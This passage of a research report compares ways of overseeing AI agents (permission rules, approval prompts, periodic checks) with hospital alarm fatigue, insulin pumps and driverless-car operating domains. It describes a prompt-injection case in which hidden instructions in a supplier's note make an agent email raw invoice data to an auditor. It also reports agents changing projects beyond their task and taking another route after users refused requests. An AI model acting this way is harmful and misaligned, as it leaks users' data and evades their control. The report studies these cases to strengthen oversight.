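Two other experiments suggest that people are more willing to decide in advance when the choice is narrower. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people whether a hypothetical assistant could share pieces of information, such as a passport number for a travel booking. On average, people chose "always share" for 33.8% of requests and "never share" for 10.7%, so they settled about 45% of decisions in advance, compared with 19% in Yan's experiment. They were much more willing to decide in advance for entertainment than for finance, where they chose "always share" only 22% of the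 time. But when the assistant asked for information it didn't need and participants wrongly believed that it did, they agreed to share it in 78% of cases, often permanently.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower rules with ConLeash, a system that lets users choose how broad a permission to give. If an agent asks to search for a price list, the user can allow that one search, searches within the current folder, or searches within a larger one. ConLeash then permits anything inside the chosen boundary and prompts the user again when the agent tries to cross it. In a study of 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with an ordinary menu, where "always allow" covered everything the tool could do.

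This is good evidence that a better choice of rules would reduce the number of "ask" answers, though the study was small and Li and colleagues were testing their own system. It doesn't isolate the effect of the rule's width, because people using ConLeash were also responding to a real request, whereas Yan's participants had to imagine future ones. It also measures how often people commit to a rule, not whether their commitments stop more harm.

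Yan's experiment has the same problem on a larger scale. Its three arrangements differed in who made the rules, when people decided, how broad the decisions were and which prompts they saw, so comparing them can't show that writing your own rules is harmful in itself. Yan also didn't test a group whose rules somebody else had written, or one that could choose only "allow" or "never", which would be the closest test of limits without approval.

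Yan counts anything outside the original request as overreach, but users can change their minds. In the approval group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport, presumably because it seemed helpful, and a user might reasonably accept an offer of travel insurance for $12. People disagree about such cases even when judging risk. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reports that reviewers of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A lower blocking rate in Yan's experiment therefore means that the original request was followed less closely, which is only sometimes more harmful.

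### Why approval looked better than it did for coding

People asked to approve each action stopped 60% of overreach in Yan's experiment, while the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Both results can be right, because the conditions favoured approval in Yan's experiment and worked against it in Anthropic's study.

Yan's participants only had to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and they spent about eight seconds on each. The coding testers were trying to finish a programming task and had to answer each prompt before they could continue. Yan had also just asked participants about close equivalents of most of the overreach they were about to see, including reading private messages and buying an unrequested pass, which must have made some of them more alert to it.

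The prompts were also easier to judge. Anybody can understand "Read your private messages" without technical knowledge and imagine minding it, whereas a tester has to work out what a shell command will do before seeing the danger in it.

The experiments also differed in the number of prompts and how many of them mattered. Yan's approval group saw 18 prompts, of which seven were overreach. The coding testers saw only one overreaching request, sometimes after dozens of ordinary prompts. Turan argues that each prompt draws on a limited pool of attention, so a prompt about a harmless action makes the reviewer less likely to catch a harmful one later. This can't be the whole explanation, since the coding testers did badly even early in a session.

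Everyday use of an assistant that asked about every action would probably come to resemble the coding study. The requests would stay easy to understand, but there would be hundreds, nearly all harmless, and the user would be busy with something else.

### When every step looks permitted

Reading each prompt carefully can miss harm that only becomes visible across several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request contains nothing to object to.

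Standing rules of the kind Yan tested would miss this as well. A rule that allows emails to the auditor allows sending the raw data as well as the totals. To catch it, a person or program has to know where the file's contents came from.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much showing reviewers that history helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions. Two-thirds of the bad requests were of the cumulative kind, and in the rest the problem was visible in the request itself.

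| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

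The last screen combined the relevant steps in a plain statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It did not show whether this broke the rules.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of arranging it better is uncertain. Between the last two screens, the adjusted difference was 7.9 points fewer bad approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The better arrangement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen.

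Half of the requests in this study were bad, far more than a real reviewer would see, so real reviewers would probably do worse than 24.2%. Good evidence also takes time to review. If the clerk in the wholesale firm spent 33 seconds on each of 500 daily payments, the reviews would take more than four and a half hours a day. Detailed evidence is practical only if something else has already reduced the number of requests, such as a limit, or software that tracks where data came from and blocks the clearest violations.

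### How often to check

Reviewers can also save time by checking the work at intervals. This too sets a limit, on how many steps the agent can take before somebody looks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to place the checks.

The researchers began by watching eight people deal with agents that had made mistakes. After spotting a bad result, people usually checked the steps from the start until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything after that point. Checking late therefore makes each mistake take longer to fix, while checking often wastes time when nothing is wrong.

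The balance depends on how reliable the agent is. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error spoils everything that follows, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is *pⁿ*. At 90% per step, ten steps all succeed 35% of the time. Zhou and colleagues combine these probabilities with the time it takes to check steps, find errors and redo work, and calculate the schedule with the lowest expected total time. That schedule has fewer checks when the agent is more reliable.

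They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time for a task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Nearly all the benefit came from catching early errors, for which the schedule saved about 29% of the time. It saved about 2% for errors in the middle and was 4.5% slower for late errors.

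The main experiment supports periodic checks over a single final check, but it had no group that checked every step, so it provides little evidence on how periodic checks compare with approving each action. It also treats every mistake as repairable if the user spends more time, which is true of a wrong item in a shopping basket but not of an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

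### What programmers say they do

People who use agents every day mix these methods. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 50.5% said they set constraints in advance, for example by putting certain folders or commands off limits. They also reported stepping in while the agent works (69.2%), checking the result at the end (52.3%), and letting the agent run with little active monitoring (40.2%).

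Nearly half of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third admitted to becoming less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, had stopped reading what the agent produced. These are self-reports, and people's actual attention is probably lower.

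Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time, the same preference Yan found. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same about administrator rights over the computer. Yan's experiment is a reason to be sceptical of such figures, since only 29% of its rule-writers banned access to private information, and many people who had said "never" later clicked yes. The practitioners may be more consistent because they know the tools and have more to lose, but Salerno and colleagues didn't observe them at work.

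Several interviewees had also seen agents do unwanted things without breaking any limit. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace because it needed that access to change one project, but the agent changed other projects too.

Refusing a request can be just as imprecise. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and took another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues argue that users need a way to reject a whole approach, so that "don't open my password file" can also mean "don't do anything that needs my password". A "never" rule for a whole category comes closer to this than a denial at a prompt, because it still applies when the agent tries something else of the same kind. Yan's participants seldom chose this kind of rule.

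## Hospital alarms and automatic insulin pumps

Yan's participants used their rules for about two minutes, but hospitals have used limits set in advance for decades, and researchers there can measure harm to patients as well as clicks. Two medical devices use such limits in nearly opposite ways. A bedside monitor measures a patient's vital signs and alerts a nurse when one crosses an alarm threshold, but it can't treat the patient. An automated insulin pump adjusts a patient's insulin every few minutes, based on readings from a glucose sensor, without anyone's approval.

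### What makes a bedside monitor sound

A monitor in an intensive care unit tracks heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen). Each measurement has its own alarm thresholds. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an American unit where the default alarm limits were a heart rate below 50 or above 120 beats a minute and an oxygen saturation below 88%. Monitors also run software that checks for abnormal heart rhythms.

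Many alarms have a delay, so that a brief dip doesn't set them off. In February 2016 the same unit lowered its oxygen threshold from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay from 10 seconds to 15. Changes like these reduce false alarms, but a patient who settles at 89% no longer sets off the alarm, and the nurse of one who drops to 70% is alerted five seconds later.

Each alarm also has a priority. On the monitors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a crisis alarm repeats a set of three beeps, a warning beeps twice, an advisory beeps once, and a message is silent text on the screen.

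Alarm manufacturers supply factory settings, hospitals usually replace some of them with their own defaults, and staff can then adjust the thresholds for a particular patient. Hospitals differ in how much they let nurses change. In the United States, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, require the hospitals it accredits to identify their most important alarms and write policies on suitable settings, on when staff can disable an alarm, and on who may set, change or switch off its thresholds. The requirement does not specify any thresholds. According to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025), the new goals replaced an older set without adding any obligations.

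### Why an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks patients 10,000 times, and a patient is in danger in 1% of those checks. The monitor sounds in 95% of dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of safe ones (its specificity). It will catch 95 of the 100 dangerous cases, but it will also sound in 5% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

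In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the proportion of checks in which danger is present, the share of alarms that are real is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

The second term in the denominator dominates when danger is rare. If danger is present in only 0.1% of checks, fewer than 2% of alarms are real, even though the monitor's accuracy has not changed.

| Monitor, with danger in 1% of 10,000 checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are real |
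|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 95 | 495 | 5 | 16% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 100 | 495 | 0 | 17% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 95 | 99 | 5 | 49% |
| Original monitor, but two readings must agree | 90 | 25 | 10 | 78% |

Perfect sensitivity hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, while a small gain in specificity triples it. The last row shows why delays help. Requiring a second reading to confirm the first removes most false alarms, but it doubles the number of misses. The calculation assumes that errors in the two readings are independent. Readings taken seconds apart often share a cause of error, such as a loose sensor, so a real delay helps less than calculated.

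### A month of alarms in San Francisco

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from UCSF's 77 adult intensive-care beds throughout March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

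Nurses with research training examined 12,671 alarms for six dangerous-sounding heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Patients can set off such an alarm by brushing their teeth, because the movement disturbs the electrical signal. Nearly half of the alarms came from one patient, whose heartbeat gave too weak a signal in some of the monitor's leads, so the false alarm rate for a typical patient may differ from 88.8%.

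Even correct alarms often required no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, including three who had asked not to be resuscitated. A nurse who ignored this alarm would therefore nearly always be right, but would occasionally miss a life-threatening episode.

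Some of the noise came from the hospital's own choices. The monitors' factory setting was to report accelerated ventricular rhythm, a disturbance that needs no treatment in hospital, with a silent message. UCSF had raised this to an audible warning, which sounded 4,361 times in the month. The hospital had also lowered the upper threshold for heart rate from 150 to 130. The monitor of one patient, who had a persistent irregular rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the threshold to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but didn't.

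Drew and colleagues judged only alarms that had gone off, so they did not measure how often monitors missed a real event. Their study therefore doesn't establish that UCSF could have raised every threshold without losing useful alarms.

### Do nurses respond more slowly?

Alarm fatigue is a loss of sensitivity to alarms among staff who hear too many of them. It drew wide attention in 2010, when a patient at a prominent American hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Alarm fatigue resembles the habit of programmers who approve an agent's prompts without reading them, although their mistake lets an action through rather than leaving a patient without help.

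For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, half in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward, for a total of 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have led to one of these. Of the alarms about the patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

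The researchers then measured how long a nurse outside the room took to come in, or look through the window, after a potentially critical alarm. They compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Response in intensive care (95% interval) | Response on the ward (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min (1.9–3.8) | 7.7 min (6.3–9.1) |
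| 30–79 | 5.3 min (4.0–6.7) | 11.5 min (9.6–13.3) |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min (4.3–12.7) | 15.6 min (11.0–20.1) |

These times come from a statistical model, and the ward's raw figures show a less consistent pattern. The median response after 80 or more alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But after the heavier exposure, a quarter of alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer after the lighter exposure.

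The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse may also have had good reason to be slow, such as having already checked on a child whose sensor kept slipping. Bonafide and colleagues found delays but could not measure harm, because too few alarms required a rescue for them to tell whether nurses were late to those. Measuring harm would take a lot of filming, since only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable in a later study of 100 children, which Becker's Hospital Review summarised in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*.

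Newer evidence points to a weaker effect, at least in emergency departments. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added one second. They took a median of 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity alarm, and an extra five alarms an hour added about a second. Confirming an alarm is quicker than walking to a bedside, so these times aren't comparable with those from Philadelphia. But the Swedish staff apparently kept responding to alarms marked urgent, even though an alarm sounded every 30 seconds in the two busier hospitals.

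### Better defaults and personal thresholds

Boston Medical Center tried to limit audible alarms to those that needed a response. Staff had noticed that some life-threatening heart rhythms set off only a warning. According to *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014), the hospital raised warning alarms to crisis alarms, which require immediate action, and had nurses tailor the settings to each patient. It also removed many lower-level alarms that needed no immediate response. Fox News (2015) reports that alarms on a 24-bed cardiac unit fell from 88,000 a week to 10,000, or from roughly 520 per bed per day to 60. When the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, the total fell from a million a week to 400,000.

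The alarm count alone is a poor measure of patient safety, since switching off every monitor would bring it to zero. Linson reports that safety improved during the six-week test, and Fox News reports that nurses responded quickly to the remaining alarms. Both reports are encouraging, but deaths and cardiac arrests are too rare for a six-week test on one unit to show whether either changed.

New defaults don't always work. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* describes a 2016 pilot project that changed alarm thresholds and delays in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit and retrained its nurses. These changes were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

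Setting thresholds for each patient should work better than any default, because the same heart rate can be normal for one patient and alarming for another. But it requires a decision for every patient, which busy staff often don't make. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that staff had changed the heart-rate thresholds for only half of patients, usually in reaction to alarms and too late to help. Yan's participants similarly put off their decisions by answering "ask".

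Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025. In one, adjusting the thresholds for heart and breathing rate by about 15% cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43%. In another, setting thresholds for each patient led to more alarms. Hardly any of the studies measured patient outcomes. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, concluded that it is uncertain which changes work best and how long the benefits last.

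Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler kind of alarm, which sounds when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, they randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne either to use fewer of these alarms or to stop using them. Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted that two extra falls per 1,000 patient-days would be acceptable, given the money, staff time and sleep lost to the alarms. This is a risk tolerance in the strict sense, which is rarely written down as a number.

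Wards that reduced their use of alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient-days, and the upper confidence limit was just within the committee's maximum of two. For wards told to stop using alarms altogether, the upper confidence limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Many wards did not keep to their assigned level of use, which makes both results less certain. Still, the hospitals could apparently do without many of these alarms.

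### Dartmouth's wide thresholds

Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center, in New Hampshire, had the opposite problem of too little monitoring for patients recovering from surgery on ordinary wards. Opioid painkillers can slow a patient's breathing dangerously, and a nurse who checks vital signs every few hours may not notice in time. Continuous monitoring would catch this, but with intensive-care thresholds it would also swamp the ward with alarms. Taenzer and Blike (2012), in *Postoperative Monitoring*, found that patients there spent about 6% of the time, or nearly an hour and a half a day on average, with an oxygen saturation below 90%, a common threshold.

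Dartmouth therefore set the oxygen threshold at 80% and the heart-rate thresholds at 50 and 140. The system paged the nurse only if the patient stayed beyond a threshold for more than 30 seconds, according to Health Data Management's *Pulse Oximetry System Slashes Rescue Events*. Nurses could adjust the settings by up to 10% on their own but needed a doctor's order for larger changes. At the children's hospital in Philadelphia, nurses needed an order for any change.

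A later review, *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence*, explains the reasoning. During an anaesthetic, a clinician constantly adjusts the treatment and needs to know about small changes. On a ward, the alarm is meant to find the few patients in serious trouble. The trade-off is that the wide threshold misses some problems, and a patient who stays at 82% for hours will not trigger a page.

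*Impact of pulse oximetry surveillance on rescue events* (Taenzer, Pyke and colleagues, 2010) compared 11 months before the system started on one unit with 10 months afterwards. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. Rates did not change on two similar surgical units without the system, so a hospital-wide trend is an unlikely explanation. In 2012, Taenzer and Blike reported that no patient on the original unit had died or suffered severe brain damage from opioid-related breathing problems since December 2007.

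The hospital extended the system to all its medical and surgical patients. Results improved in the surgical units but not in the medical units. Taenzer and Blike point out that surgical patients take more opioids and that most of their emergencies involve breathing problems, which the oxygen threshold detects. The limit was less useful for patients who deteriorated in other ways.

Randomised trials are less encouraging than Dartmouth's before-and-after comparison. Ochroch and colleagues, whose trial appears in the review *Pulse oximetry*, assigned 1,219 surgical patients to continuous or occasional oxygen monitoring. Staff transferred 6.7% of the continuously monitored patients to intensive care and 8.5% of the others, which was not a clear difference. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, combined the randomised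 evidence on several monitoring methods. The odds of death were 30% lower with continuous monitoring than with standard care, but the 95% interval ran from 64% lower to 29% higher. The result for transfers was almost identical.

These trials are too small to show whether continuous monitoring reduces deaths. Yin and colleagues calculate that a test for a 20% fall in deaths would need about 8,300 patients, and the suitable trials had 927. The trials also covered both systems that paged a nurse directly and systems that only displayed the data. Dartmouth's choice of thresholds may well have been better than most, but the evidence that it saved lives comes mainly from one hospital's evaluation of its own system.

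### Insulin without approval

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years and can cause an emergency called ketoacidosis. Too much can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness within hours. Without automation, the patient or a parent has to decide each dose, including at night.

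An automated insulin system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to a pump. About every five minutes, software uses the latest reading to adjust the dose without the user's approval. But most current products are called hybrid systems because the user still enters meals and confirms the insulin for them.

The patient and clinician program the pump's background rate and the figures it uses to calculate larger doses. Some products, such as CamAPS FX, also let them choose the glucose target, while Tandem's Control-IQ has a built-in target range. Control-IQ predicts glucose half an hour ahead, raises or lowers the background insulin accordingly, and stops it if the prediction falls below 70 mg/dL. It can add a correction dose at most once an hour. The software can therefore withhold insulin at once but add it only gradually, which is sensible because an overdose does harm much faster than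 a shortage.

If the sensor fails or loses contact for long enough, the software stops adjusting the insulin and the pump returns to the programmed background rate. This fallback doesn't require anyone to respond quickly, though the user has to take over the corrections. A plausible but wrong sensor reading is more dangerous, because the software will dose based on it. The dosing limits reduce the harm but don't prevent it.

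Wadwa and colleagues tested Control-IQ, an automated insulin system, in a 2023 trial with 102 children aged two to five. Two-thirds used the system. The rest received standard care, in which they also had glucose sensors but their parents decided the doses, using a pump or injections. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with automation and from 54.9% to 55.9% with standard care, according to the review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. The adjusted difference was 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 9.5 to 15.3), or about three extra hours a day.

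Automation achieved this without increasing time below range. Another review, *Closed-loop systems*, reports that time below range was 0.2 points lower with automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The automated group had two severe lows and the standard group had one, which is the same rate given the group sizes. One child in the automated group had ketoacidosis. These events are too few to show whether either method is safer. The system was in automatic mode 94% of the time.

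Other trials had consistent results. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials of Control-IQ and found a gain of 11.75 points in time in range, with no significant change in daytime lows. In type 2 diabetes, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) pooled ten trials of various systems with 786 people and found a gain of 22 points (*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*).

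Some systems also work without meal entries. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of one, CamAPS HX, in 26 adults who needed dialysis. Glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% with conventional treatment, and it was low 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. One person had a severe low during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. A single case proves little, but it illustrates why a fallback also needs testing.

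The trials did not compare automatic dosing with a pump that proposes each dose and waits for approval. Parents in the standard group had to come up with each dose themselves, and they could not do so every five minutes through the night. Some of the benefit of automatic dosing must therefore come from adjusting doses constantly rather than choosing them better. A pump that waited for approval would lose much of that benefit, because it would make up to 288 requests a day, compared with 187 audible alarms a day for the average intensive-care bed at UCSF.

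### Why the monitor calls so often and the pump so rarely

A hospital monitor can respond to a crossed threshold only by alerting staff, so nurses have to deal with every alarm caused by a faulty reading or a badly chosen setting. An automatic insulin pump also has alarms, such as for very low glucose, but it can respond to nearly every reading by adjusting the dose and needs a person only when that is not enough.

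The rare-event calculation also matters less for the pump. A monitor has to classify each reading as safe or dangerous, and since nearly all are safe, even a small error rate makes most alarms false. The pump's software mostly adjusts the dose in proportion to the reading. If the sensor reads slightly too high, the pump gives slightly too much insulin, and it can cut back as later readings come in.

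Hospital alarms and insulin pumps also differ in who suffers from errors. A manufacturer may face blame for a missed emergency, while the nurse has to deal with the false alarms. This gives manufacturers a reason to prefer sensitive settings, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that they deliberately choose settings with low specificity. Too much insulin and too little both harm the same patient, so pump designers can't protect themselves by erring heavily in one direction.

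Hospitals can't simply automate treatment from monitor readings the way insulin pumps do. A pump responds to glucose, which is what the patient wants to control, and insulin lowers it fairly predictably. But a heart rate of 135 might come from pain, fever, bleeding or a chronic rhythm disorder, and each needs a different response, so no single automatic treatment would be safe for all of them.

An AI agent that edits files with a saved history is closer to the insulin pump, because it can usually reverse a bad edit at the next step. An agent that sends messages to customers can't undo them this way, so its overseers may fall back on alarms. As with hospital monitors, a sensitive threshold can set off so many alarms that people stop answering them, even when the threshold is on the agent's own uncertainty. The overseers would then have to decide, as Dartmouth did, how much trouble to let pass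 without an alarm so that people still answer the rest.

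## Driverless cars and the conditions they are allowed to drive in

A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres every second, so nobody could approve each turn of its steering wheel in time. Instead, the companies that build driverless cars decide in advance where, when and in what weather the car may drive itself, an operating envelope called the operational design domain. A coding agent's sandbox is also an operating envelope, and it stays as the administrator set it, but a car can end up outside its domain halfway through a journey if fog settles. A driverless car therefore needs to detect when it is reaching the limits of its domain and respond safely.

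### What goes into the domain

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard whose terms the industry uses, defines the operational design domain as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". In one of its examples, a vehicle may drive only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

The standard also sorts driving systems into levels. A level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a driver has to watch the road constantly. A level 3 system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals. A level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, must handle reaching the limits of its domain without human help. A level 5 system would have no domain limits.

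The international standard *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023) sets out how to write a domain down. It divides the conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed things), the environment (weather, light and data connections) and moving elements, which include other traffic and the car itself. A person or a computer should be able to check each boundary objectively. A broad category includes everything under it, so a company that lists "rain" has accepted every kind of rain. If the car can handle only light rain, the domain needs a figure, such as less than 2.5 mm an hour. Programmers who let a coding agent run any Python command wrote the same kind of over-broad rule.

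A domain for an imaginary robotaxi service might look like this. The rain and speed figures follow examples in the ISO standard, and the rest are invented.

| Condition | The car may drive itself | What the software checks | Response at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Inside a mapped district of 100 square kilometres | Position on the map | Refuses the trip |
| Roads | City streets, but no motorways or railway crossings | Map | Takes another route |
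| Speed | Up to 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain | Speed and rain sensors | Slows down |
| Weather | Rain below 2.5 mm an hour, or heavier rain for up to two minutes | Rain sensor and forecast | Parks until the rain eases |
| Light | Daylight, or night on streets with working lamps | Clock and cameras | Takes another route or parks |

The software can enforce the conditions in the first two rows before the trip begins, much as the invoice agent's list of approved suppliers determines who can be paid. It has to check the other conditions while driving, using sensors that may work badly in heavy rain or darkness.

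ISO acknowledges that no practical definition covers everything a car may encounter. The table has no entry for a police officer directing traffic or a mattress in the road. It also describes one car at a time, but a power cut after dark would put every car in the fleet outside the domain at once.

### When the conditions run out

While it drives, the car compares the conditions around it with its domain. ISO wants it to foresee a boundary early enough to respond. A brief lapse in a required condition doesn't always count as leaving the domain. In one of SAE International's examples, a car that needs visible lane markings reaches a stretch where they have worn away. It continues for a short while by using its map and following the vehicle ahead, and asks the driver to take over only if the markings stay missing for longer.

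If the car really is reaching the edge of its domain, it may be able to stay inside by slowing down. If that isn't enough, a level 3 car asks its driver to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A level 4 car must carry out the fallback alone, and it may have to drive outside its domain for a while to do so.

The fallback usually aims to reach a minimal-risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car might stop in its lane, park at the roadside or return to its depot, each with quite different risks. A car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance, while pulling over requires one more manoeuvre from a system that may have just failed. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, a minimal-risk condition isn't guaranteed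 to minimise risk.

Robotaxi companies also employ remote assistants, who give a car information or advice while it continues to do the driving. For example, if a car stops for an object in its lane, an assistant might see through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. A person therefore still approves individual actions in situations the car has trouble handling.

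### Tesla's limit was in the owner's manual

In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's level 2 driving system, hit the trailer of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2017 that the owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions and private driveways, and Autopilot could not detect traffic crossing its path.

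Tesla's software enforced some limits, such as those on seat belts and speed, but it had "no hard constraint" on the type of road, although by the time of the report Autopilot could identify the type of road from GPS and map data. Tesla had defined the conditions Autopilot was meant for but relied on drivers to stay within them.

The board recommended that carmakers stop level 2 systems from running in conditions they were not designed for, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, find a way to verify that they do. The board can't enforce its recommendations. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reports that five other carmakers replied with their plans, but Tesla had not officially responded by 2021. After the crash, Tesla adjusted the timing of its hands-off warnings by road type, but drivers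 could still use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

NHTSA opened its own investigation in 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. In 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers attentive with permissive limits on Autopilot's use.

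In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every one it had built with the steering feature, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) says that the feature is intended for controlled-access highways, unless it is operating with a separate city-streets feature, and that the driver is responsible for the car throughout. People are not good at supervising a machine that rarely needs them, which weakens Tesla's position. The Williston driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes on that trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

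The recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on drivers who used the feature outside controlled-access highways, and suspended use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It didn't block the feature on other roads. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), nearly 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026. But NHTSA had already opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars were still crashing and Tesla had said that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse.

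NHTSA's figures do not separate crashes on unsuitable roads from the rest, so they can't be used to estimate how many deaths a hard limit on road type would have prevented. Such a limit would not have helped inattentive drivers on motorways. But it would have addressed the fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Tesla hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway, and the similar crash near Williston seven years earlier.

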